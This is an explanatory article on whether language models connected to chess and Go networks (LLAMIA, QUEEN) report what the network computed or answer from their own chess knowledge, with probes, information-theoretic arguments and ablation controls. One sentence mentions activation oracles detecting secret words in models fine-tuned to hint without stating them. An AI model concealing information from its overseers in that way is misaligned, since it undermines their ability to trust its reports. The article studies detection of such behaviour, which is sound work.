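# When a language model asked to read a chess or Go network answers from its own knowledge of the game

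## How a language model is made to answer questions about a game-playing network

Chess and Go programs that play far above human level rely on neural networks. Such a network takes in a position and outputs moves and an evaluation, but it cannot put anything into words. In 2026 two research groups each connected such a network to a language model, hoping to let a person ask about a position in English and get an answer that draws on the numbers the network computed. But the language model has usually been trained on a lot of writing about the game, and it can often give a sensible answer from that alone. Anyone who wants to learn about the network rather than the position needs a way to tell whether an answer draws on the network's numbers.

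Call the game network the *agent* and the language model the *decoder*. The trained component that joins them is the *bridge*.

### What the agent takes in and puts out

Leela Chess Zero, or Lc0, is an open-source chess engine modelled on DeepMind's AlphaZero. It combines a neural network with a tree search that runs the network repeatedly as it explores possible continuations. The decoders described below take their numbers from the network alone, after a single pass over one position.

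In *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022) write the network as one function, $(p, v) = f(z_0)$, where $z_0$ encodes the position. The *policy* $p$ gives a probability for each move, and the *value* $v$ estimates how the game will end.

*Beyond Search-Imitation* (2026) describes the input and output format of BT4, the Lc0 network in one of the two 2026 systems. BT4 receives the board as 64 tokens, one per square, where a token is one item in the sequence that a transformer network processes. Each token is a list of 112 numbers covering the current position and the seven before it: which piece is on the square, whether the position has repeated, who may still castle, whose turn it is, and how close the game is to a draw by the fifty-move rule. The policy output is a 64 × 64 grid of scores, one for each pair of a starting square and a destination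 square, which the network converts into probabilities over the legal moves. The value output is three probabilities, for a win, a draw and a loss.

BT4's developers trained the policy on records of self-play games to predict how often the tree search had visited each move, and they trained the value to predict the results of those games. The policy is therefore a quick guess at how often a long search would visit each move. The guess is good enough that Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, rate BT4 at grandmaster level on its policy alone, without search.

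BT4 has 15 layers between input and output. After each layer, it holds a vector of 1,024 numbers for every square, or 65,536 numbers per layer and close to a million for the whole pass. These numbers are the *activations*. Because every square has its own vector, researchers can inspect the network square by square, as Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) did with an earlier Lc0 network in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*. The papers on both 2026 systems cite that work as a reason to expect the activations to contain information worth reading.

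Each layer in these networks adds its output to the activations it receives. In AlphaZero, $z_{d+1} = z_d + f_d(z_d)$, where $z_d$ is the activations at depth $d$ and $f_d(z_d)$ is what the next layer computes from them. Information from the input, such as where the pieces stand, can therefore survive deep into the network alongside its evaluation of the position, with no label to distinguish the two.

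Go networks have the same general structure. KataGo, a leading open-source Go engine, works on the 361 intersections of the board. The version used in the experiments below holds 384 numbers for each intersection and passes them to a policy output, a value output, and a third output that predicts which player will own each intersection at the end of the game.

### Reading activations with probes

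The older way to find out what activations contain is to train a *probe*, a small model that predicts one chosen fact from the activations while the network stays fixed. McGrath and colleagues used linear probes, which are weighted sums $g(z_d) = w \cdot z_d + b$ of AlphaZero's activations $z_d$ at depth $d$. They defined a concept as a function that computes a number from the position, for instance 1 if the side to move has both its bishops and 0 otherwise. They computed that number for up to 100,000 positions from human games, searched for the weights $w$ that best recovered it from the activations, and scored each probe on 30,000 further positions. Their concepts included components of the evaluation function of Stockfish 8, a conventional engine, and 116 more that they wrote themselves.

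They repeated this at every layer and at many points in AlphaZero's training, which let them compare the results with a probe on the raw input and a probe on a network with random weights. For many concepts, both of these probes scored low, while scores in the trained network rose with depth before levelling off around the tenth of 20 layers. The result was striking because AlphaZero had never seen a human game. But the match was imperfect. As AlphaZero grew stronger, its activations first became more predictive of Stockfish's measure of threats, then less.

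A probe of this sort finds only concepts that someone has already written down, and McGrath and colleagues note that it establishes correlation, with no guarantee that the network uses the concept. Its advantage is that a weighted sum contains no knowledge of chess. If it can recover a fact about new positions from the network's activations but not from the raw input, then the network's computation has made that fact easier to read. This inference gets weaker as the reader becomes more capable, and a language model is far more capable than a weighted sum.

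### From probes to questions in English

In *LatentQA*, Pan, Chen and Steinhardt (2026, first circulated in 2024) replaced the probe with a language model that takes activations and any question as input and writes an answer. To make training data, they gave the model under study, also a language model, an instruction, such as to be a pirate, followed by an ordinary request, and saved the activations. OpenAI's o1-preview model wrote matching questions and answers about how the model would behave. For example, the right answer to a question about how the assistant will speak is "like a pirate". The dataset had 16,732 items.

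The decoder starts as a copy of the model under study. Activations from that model's layer 15 go into the decoder's layer 0, and fine-tuning raises the probability of the correct answer given the activations and the question. The researchers were concerned early on that if the saved activations covered the instruction itself, the decoder could simply pick out the instruction's words. So for part of the training, they supplied only the activations from the request that followed, which the instruction had influenced but which did not include its words.

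Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, scaled this up to about a million training examples of three kinds: the questions from *LatentQA*, yes-or-no questions about a text (is the sentiment positive?), and the task of predicting the words just before or after the point where the activations came from. The decoder's prompt contains a placeholder for each activation vector $v$. At each placeholder, training and use alike add $v$ to the decoder's own activation $h$, rescaled to match:

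$$h' = h + \lVert h \rVert \cdot \frac{v}{\lVert v \rVert}$$

The injection preserves only the direction of $v$, not its length. The resulting "oracles" worked on models unlike any in their training. One test used models that other researchers had fine-tuned to hint at a secret word without ever stating it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that looked inside the model. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) later improved the method by using a stronger injection and activations from several layers and positions at once. Karvonen and colleagues warn, in a summary that Anthropic published, that an answer may reflect the oracle's understanding more than the target model's.

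All of these decoders began as copies of their targets, so they received activations in something close to their own format. A game network doesn't offer this advantage. A language model cannot initially interpret the 1,024 numbers that Lc0 holds for the square e4, so the bridge must learn the whole translation. It learns whatever helps with the answers in its training data, so the source of those answers is as important as how the two networks are connected.

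### LLAMIA

In *Exploring Collaboration Between a Language and a Non-Language Agent*, Harini, Singh and colleagues (2026) built LLAMIA from BT4 and Qwen3, an open-weight language model they used in sizes of 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters. They kept BT4 frozen during training.

The bridge takes activations from layer 14 of BT4's 15 layers. Harini and colleagues describe its input as a single vector of 1,024 numbers for the position, although BT4 has that many for each square. A three-layer network turns this vector into 32 new vectors, each the same size as Qwen3's internal representation of a word. These fill 32 reserved places in the text that Qwen3 processes, and Qwen3 then handles them as it would handle words. Harini and colleagues chose layer 14 because it gave the lowest error in the first stage of training. Results from linear probes were consistent with this choice, as the probes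 could recover the best move two half-moves ahead in 89% of positions at layer 14, compared with 10% at layer 1. They also chose the number of vectors by trial. The average score over LLAMIA's tasks rose from 45.1 with four vectors to 56.9 with 32, and did not rise further with more.

Training has two stages. In the first, Qwen3 is frozen too, and only the bridge is trained. The prompt contains a question about the position and the 32 vectors, but no board. The target is BT4's top move, although the sample prompts also ask for an evaluation, a line of best play, a list of legal moves or a short description. Because everything else is fixed, the bridge can do better than guessing common moves only by passing on information about the particular position. The main text attributes the five million positions to the engine's self-play, while the appendices attribute them to Lichess, a public chess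 site. In either case, the labels came from BT4. This stage is the closest that either 2026 system comes to training a decoder on what the agent computed.

The second stage uses reinforcement learning and trains Qwen3 and the bridge together. For each prompt the decoder produces eight attempts, each attempt gets a score, and training shifts the decoder towards the attempts that beat the group's average. There are about 850,000 examples, and BT4 no longer supplies the correct answers:

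- For 500,000 positions the decoder must predict the move that a human player of a given strength made, with partial credit when that move ranks second or third.
- For 200,000 puzzles it must predict how hard human solvers found the puzzle and how much they liked it.
- For 150,000 annotated moves and game segments it must write commentary, which another language model, GPT-4o, scores.

Harini and colleagues write that LLAMIA receives no supervision from human moves, but their description of the first group of examples is hard to reconcile with this.

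The decoder also gets far more text in this stage. The user's message contains the position in Forsyth–Edwards Notation (FEN), a one-line code that records where every piece stands. The decoder can call tools that return a diagram of the board, the legal moves and the results of an engine search. When it requests the engine's evaluation, it receives the 32 vectors along with a written list of moves and their probabilities and values. LLAMIA can therefore get both the position and Lc0's evaluation from text, without the bridge, and Harini and colleagues ran control experiments to measure what the vectors add.

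A Go version uses the same method with KataGo, taking activations from just before the network's outputs branch off. Harini and colleagues trained it on 8,000 positions for one task, predicting human moves. It matched the human's move 48% of the time for players ranked 5 kyu, who are mid-level amateurs, and 50% of the time for players ranked 5 dan, who are strong amateurs. A specialised KataGo network that imitates human players matched 46% and 50% of moves, respectively.

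### QUEEN

Bhaskar, Cheng and Chen (2026), in *Language Models That Play Chess and Explain Their Moves*, used a different approach with QUEEN. Their agent is BT5, a related Lc0 network that also has 15 layers and 1,024 numbers per square. Their decoder is SmolLM3-3B, a general-purpose language model with little or no training on chess. This initially reduces some of the concern about prior knowledge, but the later training includes a good deal of chess.

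The bridge works by *cross-attention*. At 16 depths in the decoder, Bhaskar and colleagues inserted a new block that lets each word under construction look over the agent's 64 square vectors, weigh them by relevance, and add a mixture of them to its own representation:

$$d' = d + \tanh(\alpha)\cdot \text{CrossAttention}(d, e)$$

Here $d$ is the decoder's activation, $e$ represents the agent's activations, and $\alpha$ is a learned number that starts at zero. The bridge therefore contributes nothing at first, and its contribution grows gradually during training. Early blocks connect to early layers of BT5 and later blocks to later layers, so the decoder has access to every depth of the agent, whereas LLAMIA has access to only one. The blocks contain about 470 million parameters, more than the agent itself.

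QUEEN gives its decoder much less information as text than LLAMIA does. The FEN goes only to BT5, so the decoder has to get the board through the bridge. Its text input is the question or, in later training, a fixed instruction to analyse the position.

Bhaskar and colleagues trained the bridge on a four-stage curriculum of questions, keeping both the agent and the decoder frozen. They gave the decoder new tokens for the 64 squares and 12 kinds of piece, partly because words such as "bishop" and "knight" also have meanings outside chess. The positions came from Lichess, and a program generated and checked every answer.

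| Stage | What the questions concern | Example | Held-out accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Where the pieces stand | Which pieces are on the g-file? | 99.97% |
| 2 | What the pieces can do | Which pieces can give check? | 98.97% |
| 3 | Where the pieces stand after one to eight given moves | What is on the fourth rank after the bishop goes to h4? | 99.97% |
| 4 | What the pieces can do after such moves | What attacks or defends d5 after the pawn goes to e4? | 96.07% |

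These very high scores show that the bridge transmits the board almost without loss. They don't measure how BT5 evaluates the board, because no question in the curriculum is about which move BT5 rates highest or which side it estimates is winning. A program answered all the questions using the FEN and the rules of chess.

QUEEN learns to write explanations in a later phase, which also trains the decoder's own weights. Bhaskar and colleagues had GPT-5.6-Sol, an OpenAI model, analyse 15,000 positions. They kept the 8,602 analyses whose recommended move was legal and, according to Stockfish, not a serious mistake, and trained QUEEN to write in that style. Seven rounds of self-improvement followed. In each round, QUEEN picked three promising moves in a position and analysed the positions they led to. Another language model, Qwen3.8-27B, merged the three analyses into one explanation of the original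 position. Stockfish checked the results at several points, and QUEEN then trained on those that passed. QUEEN's playing strength rose from an estimated 1782 to 2697 Elo, close to the 2730 of a median grandmaster in fast games on Lichess.

### What counts as a good answer in each system

Neither group set out to build a tool that reports what the agent computed. Harini and colleagues wanted to show that a language model works better with an engine's activations than with a written summary of its output. They describe LLAMIA as giving other models "faithful access" to the engine's expertise, but none of their six benchmark tasks takes BT4's own policy or value as the correct answer. The commentary score comes closest, because GPT-4o receives Lc0's preferred lines as background. Training on the largest task works against such reporting, since a decoder must often disregard the engine's choice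 to predict a weak club player's move. By GPT-4o's classification, LLAMIA consulted the engine and then departed from its advice in 48% of episodes.

Bhaskar and colleagues wanted QUEEN to play strong moves and explain them readably. When they assemble an explanation for training, they replace its numerical evaluation with Stockfish's. If QUEEN then writes that White is ahead by half a pawn, it has learned to match Stockfish's estimate, even though it never receives Stockfish's activations. The researchers also warn against a shortcut in which QUEEN merely reconstructs BT5's policy and attaches an explanation afterwards. Avoiding this shortcut is reasonable for teaching chess, but someone studying BT5 would need at least an accurate reconstruction of its policy.

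## Three ways a decoder can arrive at a correct answer

Suppose someone gives a decoder Lc0's activations for a position, asks which move the network prefers, and gets the right answer. The decoder could have arrived at it in three ways:

1. It guessed from the question and its general knowledge of the game. If the question mentions that Black has just captured a knight, "White recaptures" is a good guess whatever the network computed.
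2. It used the activations to work out where the pieces stand, then chose a move using its own knowledge. This is *board recovery*.
3. It read the network's own assessment of the moves from the activations.

Reading the network's assessment is the only one of the three ways that gives a *faithful answer*, meaning one that is right because it reflects what the agent computed. Guessing and board recovery both give *own-knowledge answers*. Board recovery is harder to detect than guessing because the decoder depends on the activations. Without them, it doesn't know the board and its answers become much less accurate. But the only thing it takes from them is the board, which the person asking already had.

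Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2026), in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, raise the same problem for decoders that read language models. They call information *privileged* if someone can get it by inspecting a model's internal states but not by prompting the model. By that standard, a chess network's preferred move isn't privileged, since anyone can run the network and look at its policy. The preferred move is a good test question because the policy provides an answer key. Learning why the network prefers that move would be more interesting, but none of the network's outputs provides an answer key for that.

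### Three questions about one position

The answer to "Which piece is on e5?" depends only on the board, not on the agent's opinion of the position. If the decoder isn't given the board as text, as in QUEEN, it has to get the answer from the activations or guess that the square is empty, which will often be right. Unless it was a guess, a correct answer shows that the bridge transmits the position. A decoder that can answer this question for every square has all the information it needs for board recovery.

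A decoder could correctly answer "Is the king safe?" in any of the three ways. If most kings in the training positions were safe, "yes" is a good guess even without the activations. A decoder that has recovered the board can find a castled king behind three unmoved pawns and use general chess knowledge to judge it safe. Or it might use information in the activations that the agent itself uses to estimate danger to the king. The question is also ambiguous, since it could be about the position or about the agent's assessment of it. A decoder that learned from human commentary will answer about the position. Neither the policy nor the value includes a separate estimate of king safety, so we can't use them to check whether the answer matches the agent's assessment.

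The network's policy determines the correct answer to "Which move does this network prefer?", but a decoder can answer without using the network's assessment. When the network prefers the move a good player would choose, guessing, board recovery and faithful reading can all produce the same answer.

### Why overall accuracy hides the difference

Suppose a test has 1,000 positions, and the agent plays the standard move, the one that ordinary knowledge of the game recommends, in 850 of them. The other 150 are *disagreement positions*. Three decoders each try to name the agent's move.

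| Decoder | All 1,000 positions | 850 standard positions | 150 disagreement positions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always names the standard move | 85% | 100% | 0% |
| Reads the agent's choice with 90% accuracy everywhere | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| Reads the agent's choice perfectly half the time, otherwise names the standard move | 92.5% | 100% | 50% |

The decoder that ignores the agent scores only five points below the one that reads it. With 100 test positions instead of 1,000, the margin of error on each score would be six or seven points, which could easily hide the gap. The disagreement positions would still separate the two decoders. Out of about 15, the decoder that reads the agent should get 13 or 14 right and the other none.

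Overall accuracy can also rank decoders in the wrong order. The half-and-half decoder has the highest overall accuracy, although it uses no information from the agent in half of the positions. A decoder that read the agent with 80% accuracy in every position would score lower than the one that never reads the agent.

What counts as a disagreement position depends on the decoder. A decoder that has learned a lot of chess may choose the same surprising move as the engine on its own, so its score there would prove little. The most informative positions are those where the agent's move differs from the one the decoder would choose by itself. For language models, Li and colleagues likewise suggest collecting inputs on which the target and the decoder give different answers, then checking whether the target's activations change the decoder's answer.

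Their experiments show that the problem occurs in practice. They took decoders trained on the *LatentQA* data and asked them questions from six categories that earlier researchers had used, such as a country's currency or an athlete's sport. The target model, Llama 3.1 8B, processed a text that mentioned the country or athlete, and the decoder answered from the activations. On average, the decoder was right 64% of the time, the same as an ordinary copy of Llama that read the text and the question. With Ministral 8B, the decoder scored 61% and the ordinary copy 68%.

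Li and colleagues then built the equivalent of board recovery by training a separate model to reconstruct the input text from the activations at layer 15. They gave an ordinary Llama only the reconstruction and the question. It also averaged 64%, though it did worse than the decoder on both categories about athletes and better on the one about foods. So the decoder could have gotten most of its score by recovering the text and answering from general knowledge, but the benchmark results don't show whether it did. When Li and colleagues trained the target on invented people with shuffled attributes, so that general knowledge was no help, the decoder got 8% or less in every category.

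### What activations can add to the board

There is a theoretical objection to the whole idea of learning about an agent from its activations. Write $x$ for the position as the agent receives it and $w$ for the agent's weights. The activations are $z = f_w(x)$ and the preferred move is $m = g_w(x)$. For one known agent, $w$ never changes, so $x$ determines both. Let $H(m \mid x)$ be the uncertainty, in bits, that remains about $m$ once $x$ is known. It is zero, and therefore

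$$I(m; z \mid x) = H(m \mid x) - H(m \mid x, z) = 0 - 0 = 0.$$

The left side is the Shannon information that the activations add about the move for someone who already has the board. They add none.

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, proved a result of this kind for the language model BERT. BERT computes its activations from a sentence, so by the data-processing inequality they can't contain more information than the sentence does about, say, which words are nouns. If every sentence also produces different activations, someone could in principle recover the sentence from them, so the activations and the sentence contain the same information. Pimentel and colleagues concluded that a perfect probe would give insight into language but not into BERT's representations. By the same reasoning, a perfect reader of Lc0's activations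 would find nothing that it couldn't have worked out from the position.

Working out BT4's move from the board alone would require a reader to reproduce what BT4 does with 240 million parameters. Shannon's definition ignores how much computation that takes. Pimentel and colleagues found that, in six of 11 languages, their probes did slightly worse at identifying parts of speech from BERT's activations than from a fixed list of word vectors, although in theory the activations contain at least as much information. They attributed this to the difficulty of extracting the information with limited training data, and urged researchers to define "ease of extraction" more rigorously.

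#### Limiting the reader

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020) give such a definition in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*. Their example is an intercepted message in code. In Shannon's terms, the coded message contains as much information about the enemy's plans as the decoded one, since unlimited computation could break the code. But the coded message is useless to a reader who can't break the code, and decoding it creates information that the reader can use.

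To measure this, they fix a set $\mathcal{V}$ of prediction methods available to the reader. Given an input $r$, a method $f$ assigns a probability $f[r](y)$ to each possible answer $y$. The reader's remaining uncertainty is the average penalty under the best method in the set:

$$H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid R) = \inf_{f \in \mathcal{V}} \mathbb{E}\big[-\log f[r](y)\big]$$

The *$\mathcal{V}$-information* from $R$ to $Y$ is the amount by which seeing $R$ reduces this uncertainty, $I_{\mathcal{V}}(R \to Y) = H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y) - H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid R)$. If $\mathcal{V}$ contains every possible function, it equals Shannon information. If $\mathcal{V}$ contains only weighted sums, or only language models of a certain size, then activations can provide more $\mathcal{V}$-information than the board the agent computed them from.

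A reader that already has the board needs one more step, which Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*, supply. They train one probe on a baseline $B$ together with the activations $Z$, and another on the baseline with zeros in place of the activations. The difference in performance estimates

$$I_{\mathcal{V}}(Z \to Y \mid B) = H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid B) - H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid B, Z).$$

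In chess, $B$ would be the board and $Y$ the agent's move. Suppose, with invented numbers again, that a decoder with only the board gives the agent's actual move a probability of 50% in every position, an uncertainty of 1 bit. If the decoder also has the activations, the probability rises to 80% and the uncertainty falls to about 0.32 bits. The activations therefore add 0.68 bits of usable information.

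Training one decoder on the board and another on the activations, then comparing them, can understate what a layer has added. The layer may have lost some details of the board while gaining an evaluation, and the comparison would count the loss against it. Hewitt and colleagues found a similar effect in the language model RoBERTa, where information about parts of speech seemed to decay in the later layers. When they also gave the probe the original word vectors, they found that only the information those vectors already supplied had decayed, and what RoBERTa had added from context was still there.

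A positive result in chess needs careful interpretation, because the activations might improve a language model's answers even if it takes nothing from the agent's evaluation. The model may get the board more easily from a well-trained bridge than from FEN, in which case the activations would help by presenting the same board in a more convenient form. The result also depends on how well the decoder itself plays, because the activations can add less to a stronger player's answers.

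#### Letting the agent vary

The other way to avoid the objection is to stop using a single known agent. If $w$ can change from question to question, the board no longer determines the move, so $H(m \mid x)$ is above zero.

Suppose two agents choose different moves in 40% of positions, and a coin toss decides which one supplies the activations. In those positions, the board leaves 1 bit of uncertainty about the move, so the average over all positions is 0.4 bits. A decoder that has only the board and the question can't score above 80%, even if it has memorised both agents' habits, because it can get only the 60% where they agree and half of the rest. The activations can supply the missing 0.4 bits. Because this is Shannon information, a stronger decoder can't recover it from the board and the question alone.

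A decoder might still answer correctly by identifying which agent produced the activations and recalling what that agent usually plays. Testing with an agent that was absent from training makes this much harder.

### Why training favours own-knowledge answers

Training makes the expected answer more probable, however the decoder arrives at it. In the usual method, the push on each output score equals the gap between the decoder's probability and the target, which is 1 for the right word and 0 for the others. If the decoder already gives the right move a probability of 95% from general knowledge, the push on that move's score is only 0.05. In the 1,000-position example, almost all of the push to make the bridge transmit the agent's assessment soon comes from the 150 disagreement positions, because the decoder can answer the 850 standard positions from general knowledge.

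That pressure exists only if the expected answers come from the agent. If they come from human players or another engine, training can make the decoder less faithful to the agent. Suppose the answer key for the 1,000 positions always lists the standard move. A decoder that always names the standard move matches the key on all 1,000. A decoder that reads the agent with 90% accuracy matches it on 765 of the 850 standard positions. On the other 150, where the agent disagrees with the standard move, it can match the key only by misreading the agent, which adds at most 15, for a total of 780.

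LLAMIA's first training stage favors reading the answer from BT4, since the expected answer is BT4's top move. General chess knowledge can predict some of those moves, but Qwen3 is a weak player. A control version trained without an engine matched human moves 34% of the time, against 53% for LLAMIA. Harini and colleagues also keep Qwen3 frozen in this stage, so passing BT4's move through the bridge is probably easier than passing the board and having Qwen3 find the move. The second stage removes this advantage, because Qwen3's weights start to change and the expected answers no longer come from BT4.

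QUEEN's training makes board recovery especially likely, since it teaches the bridge to transmit the board and the decoder to find good moves. Bhaskar and colleagues compared QUEEN's choices with BT5's in 1,000 positions that each had at least five moves of nearly equal value. The two chose the same move in 46% of positions. QUEEN chose another of BT5's top five moves in 39% and a move outside the top five in 15%. Bhaskar and colleagues take this as evidence that QUEEN isn't just copying BT5's policy, which seems right. It also means that QUEEN's recommendation is a poor guide to which move BT5 ranks highest, at least when several moves are about equally good. The comparison can't show how much QUEEN relies on BT5's evaluation to choose a move and how much it uses BT5 only to read the board.

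A decoder can answer from its own knowledge more easily about games than about most subjects. Everything that matters is on the board or in the record of moves, so a decoder that recovers the position has all the evidence that the agent had. By contrast, general knowledge would not reveal that a language model had been secretly instructed to talk like a pirate. Games also have objectively good and bad moves, so a decoder and an agent can agree on a move because it is the best one, as two strong players who have never met often do.

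### How well language models play on their own

The size of the problem depends on how well the decoder itself plays chess. Bhaskar and colleagues had several language models play 32 games each against eight engines and estimated their ratings on the Lichess scale. With high reasoning effort, Gemini-3.1-Pro reached 2201 and GPT-5.6-Sol 2071, compared with 2470 for the median FIDE master, a title two levels below grandmaster. On 1,000 positions from human games, Gemini's recommended move avoided a serious mistake 89% of the time and GPT-5.6-Sol's 87%. Avoiding a serious mistake is easier than naming the move a particular agent prefers, but these models don't need an engine's activations to give sensible answers about ordinary positions.

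Newer models don't seem to be far ahead of that. An independent leaderboard, chessbenchllm's *LLMs ranked by Lichess Classical rating*, rates GPT-6 Astra at 1996 after 61 games and Claude Fable 5.2 at 1867 after 11. These ratings are for slower games, so they aren't directly comparable with those in the QUEEN paper. With only 11 games, the uncertainty range for Claude Fable 5.2's rating is more than 400 points wide.

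Small models start from a much lower level. C1-4B, a four-billion-parameter model trained specifically on chess, lost all 32 of its games in the same comparison. A decoder such as QUEEN learns its chess during training, so the relevant measure is how much it knows when someone questions it.

Language models also play much better in some positions than in others. Pleiss, Schiffer and von Weizsäcker (2026), in *Disentangling generalization and memorization in large language models using chess*, tested them on 500 positions of each of three kinds. Familiar positions had occurred at least 1,000 times in a database of master games. Unfamiliar ones came from ten random legal moves by each side. For the strangest, a program placed the kings and up to ten other pieces per side on random squares. The models received the position in FEN and had to name the strongest move. The researchers measured the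 average loss per move in centipawns, or hundredths of a pawn, and counted an illegal move as a loss of 1,000. These are the results for two models from late 2025 and early 2026, at their lowest reasoning settings:

| Model and measure | Familiar positions | After random moves | Randomly placed pieces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash, illegal moves | 0.2% | 8.2% | 51.6% |
| Gemini 3 Flash, average loss | 14 | 207 | 729 |
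| Claude Opus 4.6, illegal moves | 2.2% | 17.0% | 72.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, average loss | 35 | 434 | 830 |

The illegal moves are the most informative result because the rules are the same in every position. Lc0, with two seconds to search, never played an illegal move and lost 25 centipawns on average. More reasoning helps, and at a moderate setting it cut GPT-5's average loss by 72%. But GPT-5 still lost 299 centipawns per move with randomly placed pieces, compared with 12 in familiar positions, and it used about five times as many tokens to reach that result. A decoder that answers in a few words can't do that much reasoning.

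Pleiss and colleagues caution that strange positions may also be harder tactically, and that they tried only one way of writing down the board. Some of Claude's answers were counted as illegal moves because their software couldn't read the format. Even so, well-known openings are the worst place to test whether a decoder's answers are faithful, because a language model knows them best. In strange positions that knowledge fails while the agent still plays sensibly, so a decoder that names the agent's move is more likely to have read it from the activations. A wrong answer is harder to interpret, because a bridge trained on ordinary games may also work poorly there.

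### Why plausible answers are weak evidence

Whether a decoder's explanations make sense is a poor test of the decoder. In chess, it isn't even a reliable check on the facts. Hebbar, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucinations on the Board*, examined GCC-Eval, an earlier method in which a language model scores chess commentary using reference commentary and engine analysis. In one example, GCC-Eval gave 4.9 out of 5 to a fluent commentary that got two of its three factual claims wrong and included none of the expert's main ideas.

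To find out how common this was, they collected 500 commentaries from five language models. They split each commentary into claims and had GPT-5.4 check them using chess software that could look up pieces, attacks and legal moves. In 264 of the commentaries, at least half of the checkable claims were wrong. GCC-Eval had still scored 40% of those 264 at 4 or more for relevance, and 25% at 4 or more for completeness. The checking method is imperfect, but when it marked a claim wrong, strong human players agreed between 83% and 94% of the time.

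Better fact-checking would make the commentary more accurate without making it more faithful. Suppose a decoder explains a move by saying that the knight on f5 attacks g7, and software confirms that it does. The agent may still have preferred the move for an unrelated reason, and the decoder may have noticed the attack after recovering the board. In that case, the statement would be true of the position but reveal nothing about the network.

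The scores for the two 2026 systems don't show where the stated reasons came from. Bhaskar and colleagues had GPT-5.6-Sol rate QUEEN's prose for fluency, choice of variations, and use of chess concepts. The prose could score well on all three without giving BT5's reasons. Harini and colleagues asked skilled players to compare LLAMIA's commentary with that of a version that received the engine's output only as text. The players preferred LLAMIA's in 72% of 180 judgements, so the activations did improve the commentary. The players could judge the chess, but they could not tell whether the reasons came from BT4 or from Qwen3.

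## Removing, shuffling and randomising the activations

One can test directly whether a decoder uses an agent's activations by removing or replacing them and asking the same questions again. If the answers are just as good, the decoder wasn't getting anything useful from the activations. If the answers get worse, the reason depends on what replaced the activations and whether the decoder was trained with such replacements.

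### Earlier versions of these controls

Researchers who build systems to answer questions about pictures found that their models could answer from their own knowledge long before anyone connected a language model to a chess network. *Ask Your Neurons* (2015) reports that a version of its model trained without the pictures answered 17.15% of the questions correctly, while the best version with vision answered 19.43%. People who guessed without seeing the pictures got 7.86%, so the model without vision had probably learned which answers were common in that dataset, as well as some common sense.

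Researchers began to regularly include blind models of this kind with new datasets, as *Overcoming Language Priors in Visual Question Answering with Adversarial Regularization* (2018) notes, but the problem persisted. *MIRAGE* (2026) tested Gemini-3-Pro, Gemini-2.5-Pro, GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 on visual benchmarks with and without the images. Every model kept more than half of its accuracy on every benchmark when the images were removed.

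Researchers who work with probes also worried that a flexible probe might learn a task itself instead of finding the answer in the activations. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed checking for this with a *control task*. They gave every word in the vocabulary a random part of speech, so that "dog" might always count as a preposition, and trained probes to predict these labels from the activations of a language model called ELMo. A probe can identify the word from the activations, but it has to memorise the label. *Selectivity* is accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task. A linear probe scored 97.2% on real parts of speech and 71.2% on random ones, a selectivity of 26.0. A probe with one hidden layer scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of only 4.5, so its success on the real task is much weaker evidence about ELMo.

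Control tasks are harder to interpret when the reader is a language model. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) used a prompted language model as the probe, which scored 74.48% on randomly assigned part-of-speech labels. It was the least selective probe in the comparison, although another test in the paper had suggested the opposite. Pimentel and colleagues object to control tasks more generally, because a control task gives "love" the same label wherever it occurs, whereas in real part-of-speech tagging it can be a noun or a verb. The best strategy on the control task is therefore simply to memorise the labels.

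A more basic problem for game decoders is that knowing chess doesn't help predict random labels. If a decoder couldn't learn random "best moves" assigned to positions, it would look highly selective, even if it answered every real question from its own knowledge of chess. Controls that keep the real questions and change the activations address this problem more directly.

### What each control can rule out

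Each replacement keeps some properties of the real activations and removes others:

| What the decoder receives | What stays the same | Explanation that a lower score counts against |
|---|---|---|
| No activations | The question and any text | The question and text were enough |
| Zeros | The number of vectors | The same, but zeros can also disrupt the decoder |
| *Random activations* (noise) | The number of vectors, their size and scale | Any extra input of the right size would help |
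| *Shuffled activations* from another position | Everything except the match with the position | Typical activations from this agent would help, whatever the position |
| Partly shuffled activations | Most of the match with the position | The same, but the evidence is weaker |
| Another network's encoding of the same board | The board, if the encoding is complete | Any encoding of the board in this form would help |

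Noise is a useful control because a language model can benefit from extra input positions even when they contain no useful information. *Reading Between the Dots* (2026) studies the hidden computation that DeepSeek V3, an open-weight language model, performs while processing rows of dots. Similarly, 32 additional vectors might improve a decoder's answers just by giving it more positions to compute with, and noise provides the same extra positions.

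But noise differs from real activations in other ways besides lacking information about the position, and a decoder might do badly with it only because its training included nothing similar. *Removing Timing Shortcuts Improves Non-Invasive Brain-to-Text* (2026) addresses this problem in a system that turns brain recordings into text, where a language model can also make up for poor recordings with its knowledge of likely sentences. Replacing the recordings with noise also destroys their structure in space and time, so the paper adds a second control. This control randomly permutes the representations computed from real recordings, which breaks only their match with the correct words.

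*Reading Between the Dots* includes a complete shuffle. For each example, the researchers turned DeepSeek V3's hidden states into a list of 50 words, and Claude Haiku, a smaller language model, used the list to rank guesses at the answer. On one task, its first guess was right in 74.6% of 350 examples. When each list came from a different example of the same task, that fell to 0.6%, so Haiku can't have been getting many of those answers from the question alone.

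In chess, how much accuracy drops would depend on which position supplied the activations. Two positions a few moves apart in the same game share most of their pieces and often the same plan, so many answers would still be correct after the swap. In an unrelated game, both kings might be on different squares. A decoder that also had the board as text would then receive two incompatible descriptions and might do worse than with no activations, which would show that it wasn't ignoring them.

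The last control in the table tests board recovery most directly, because it can preserve the board while removing everything the agent computed about it. But the other network may encode the board less completely. One alternative would be a copy of the agent with random weights, which receives the same input but has learned nothing about chess. McGrath and colleagues used such a copy as a comparison for their probes of AlphaZero.

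### Changing the activations of a finished decoder

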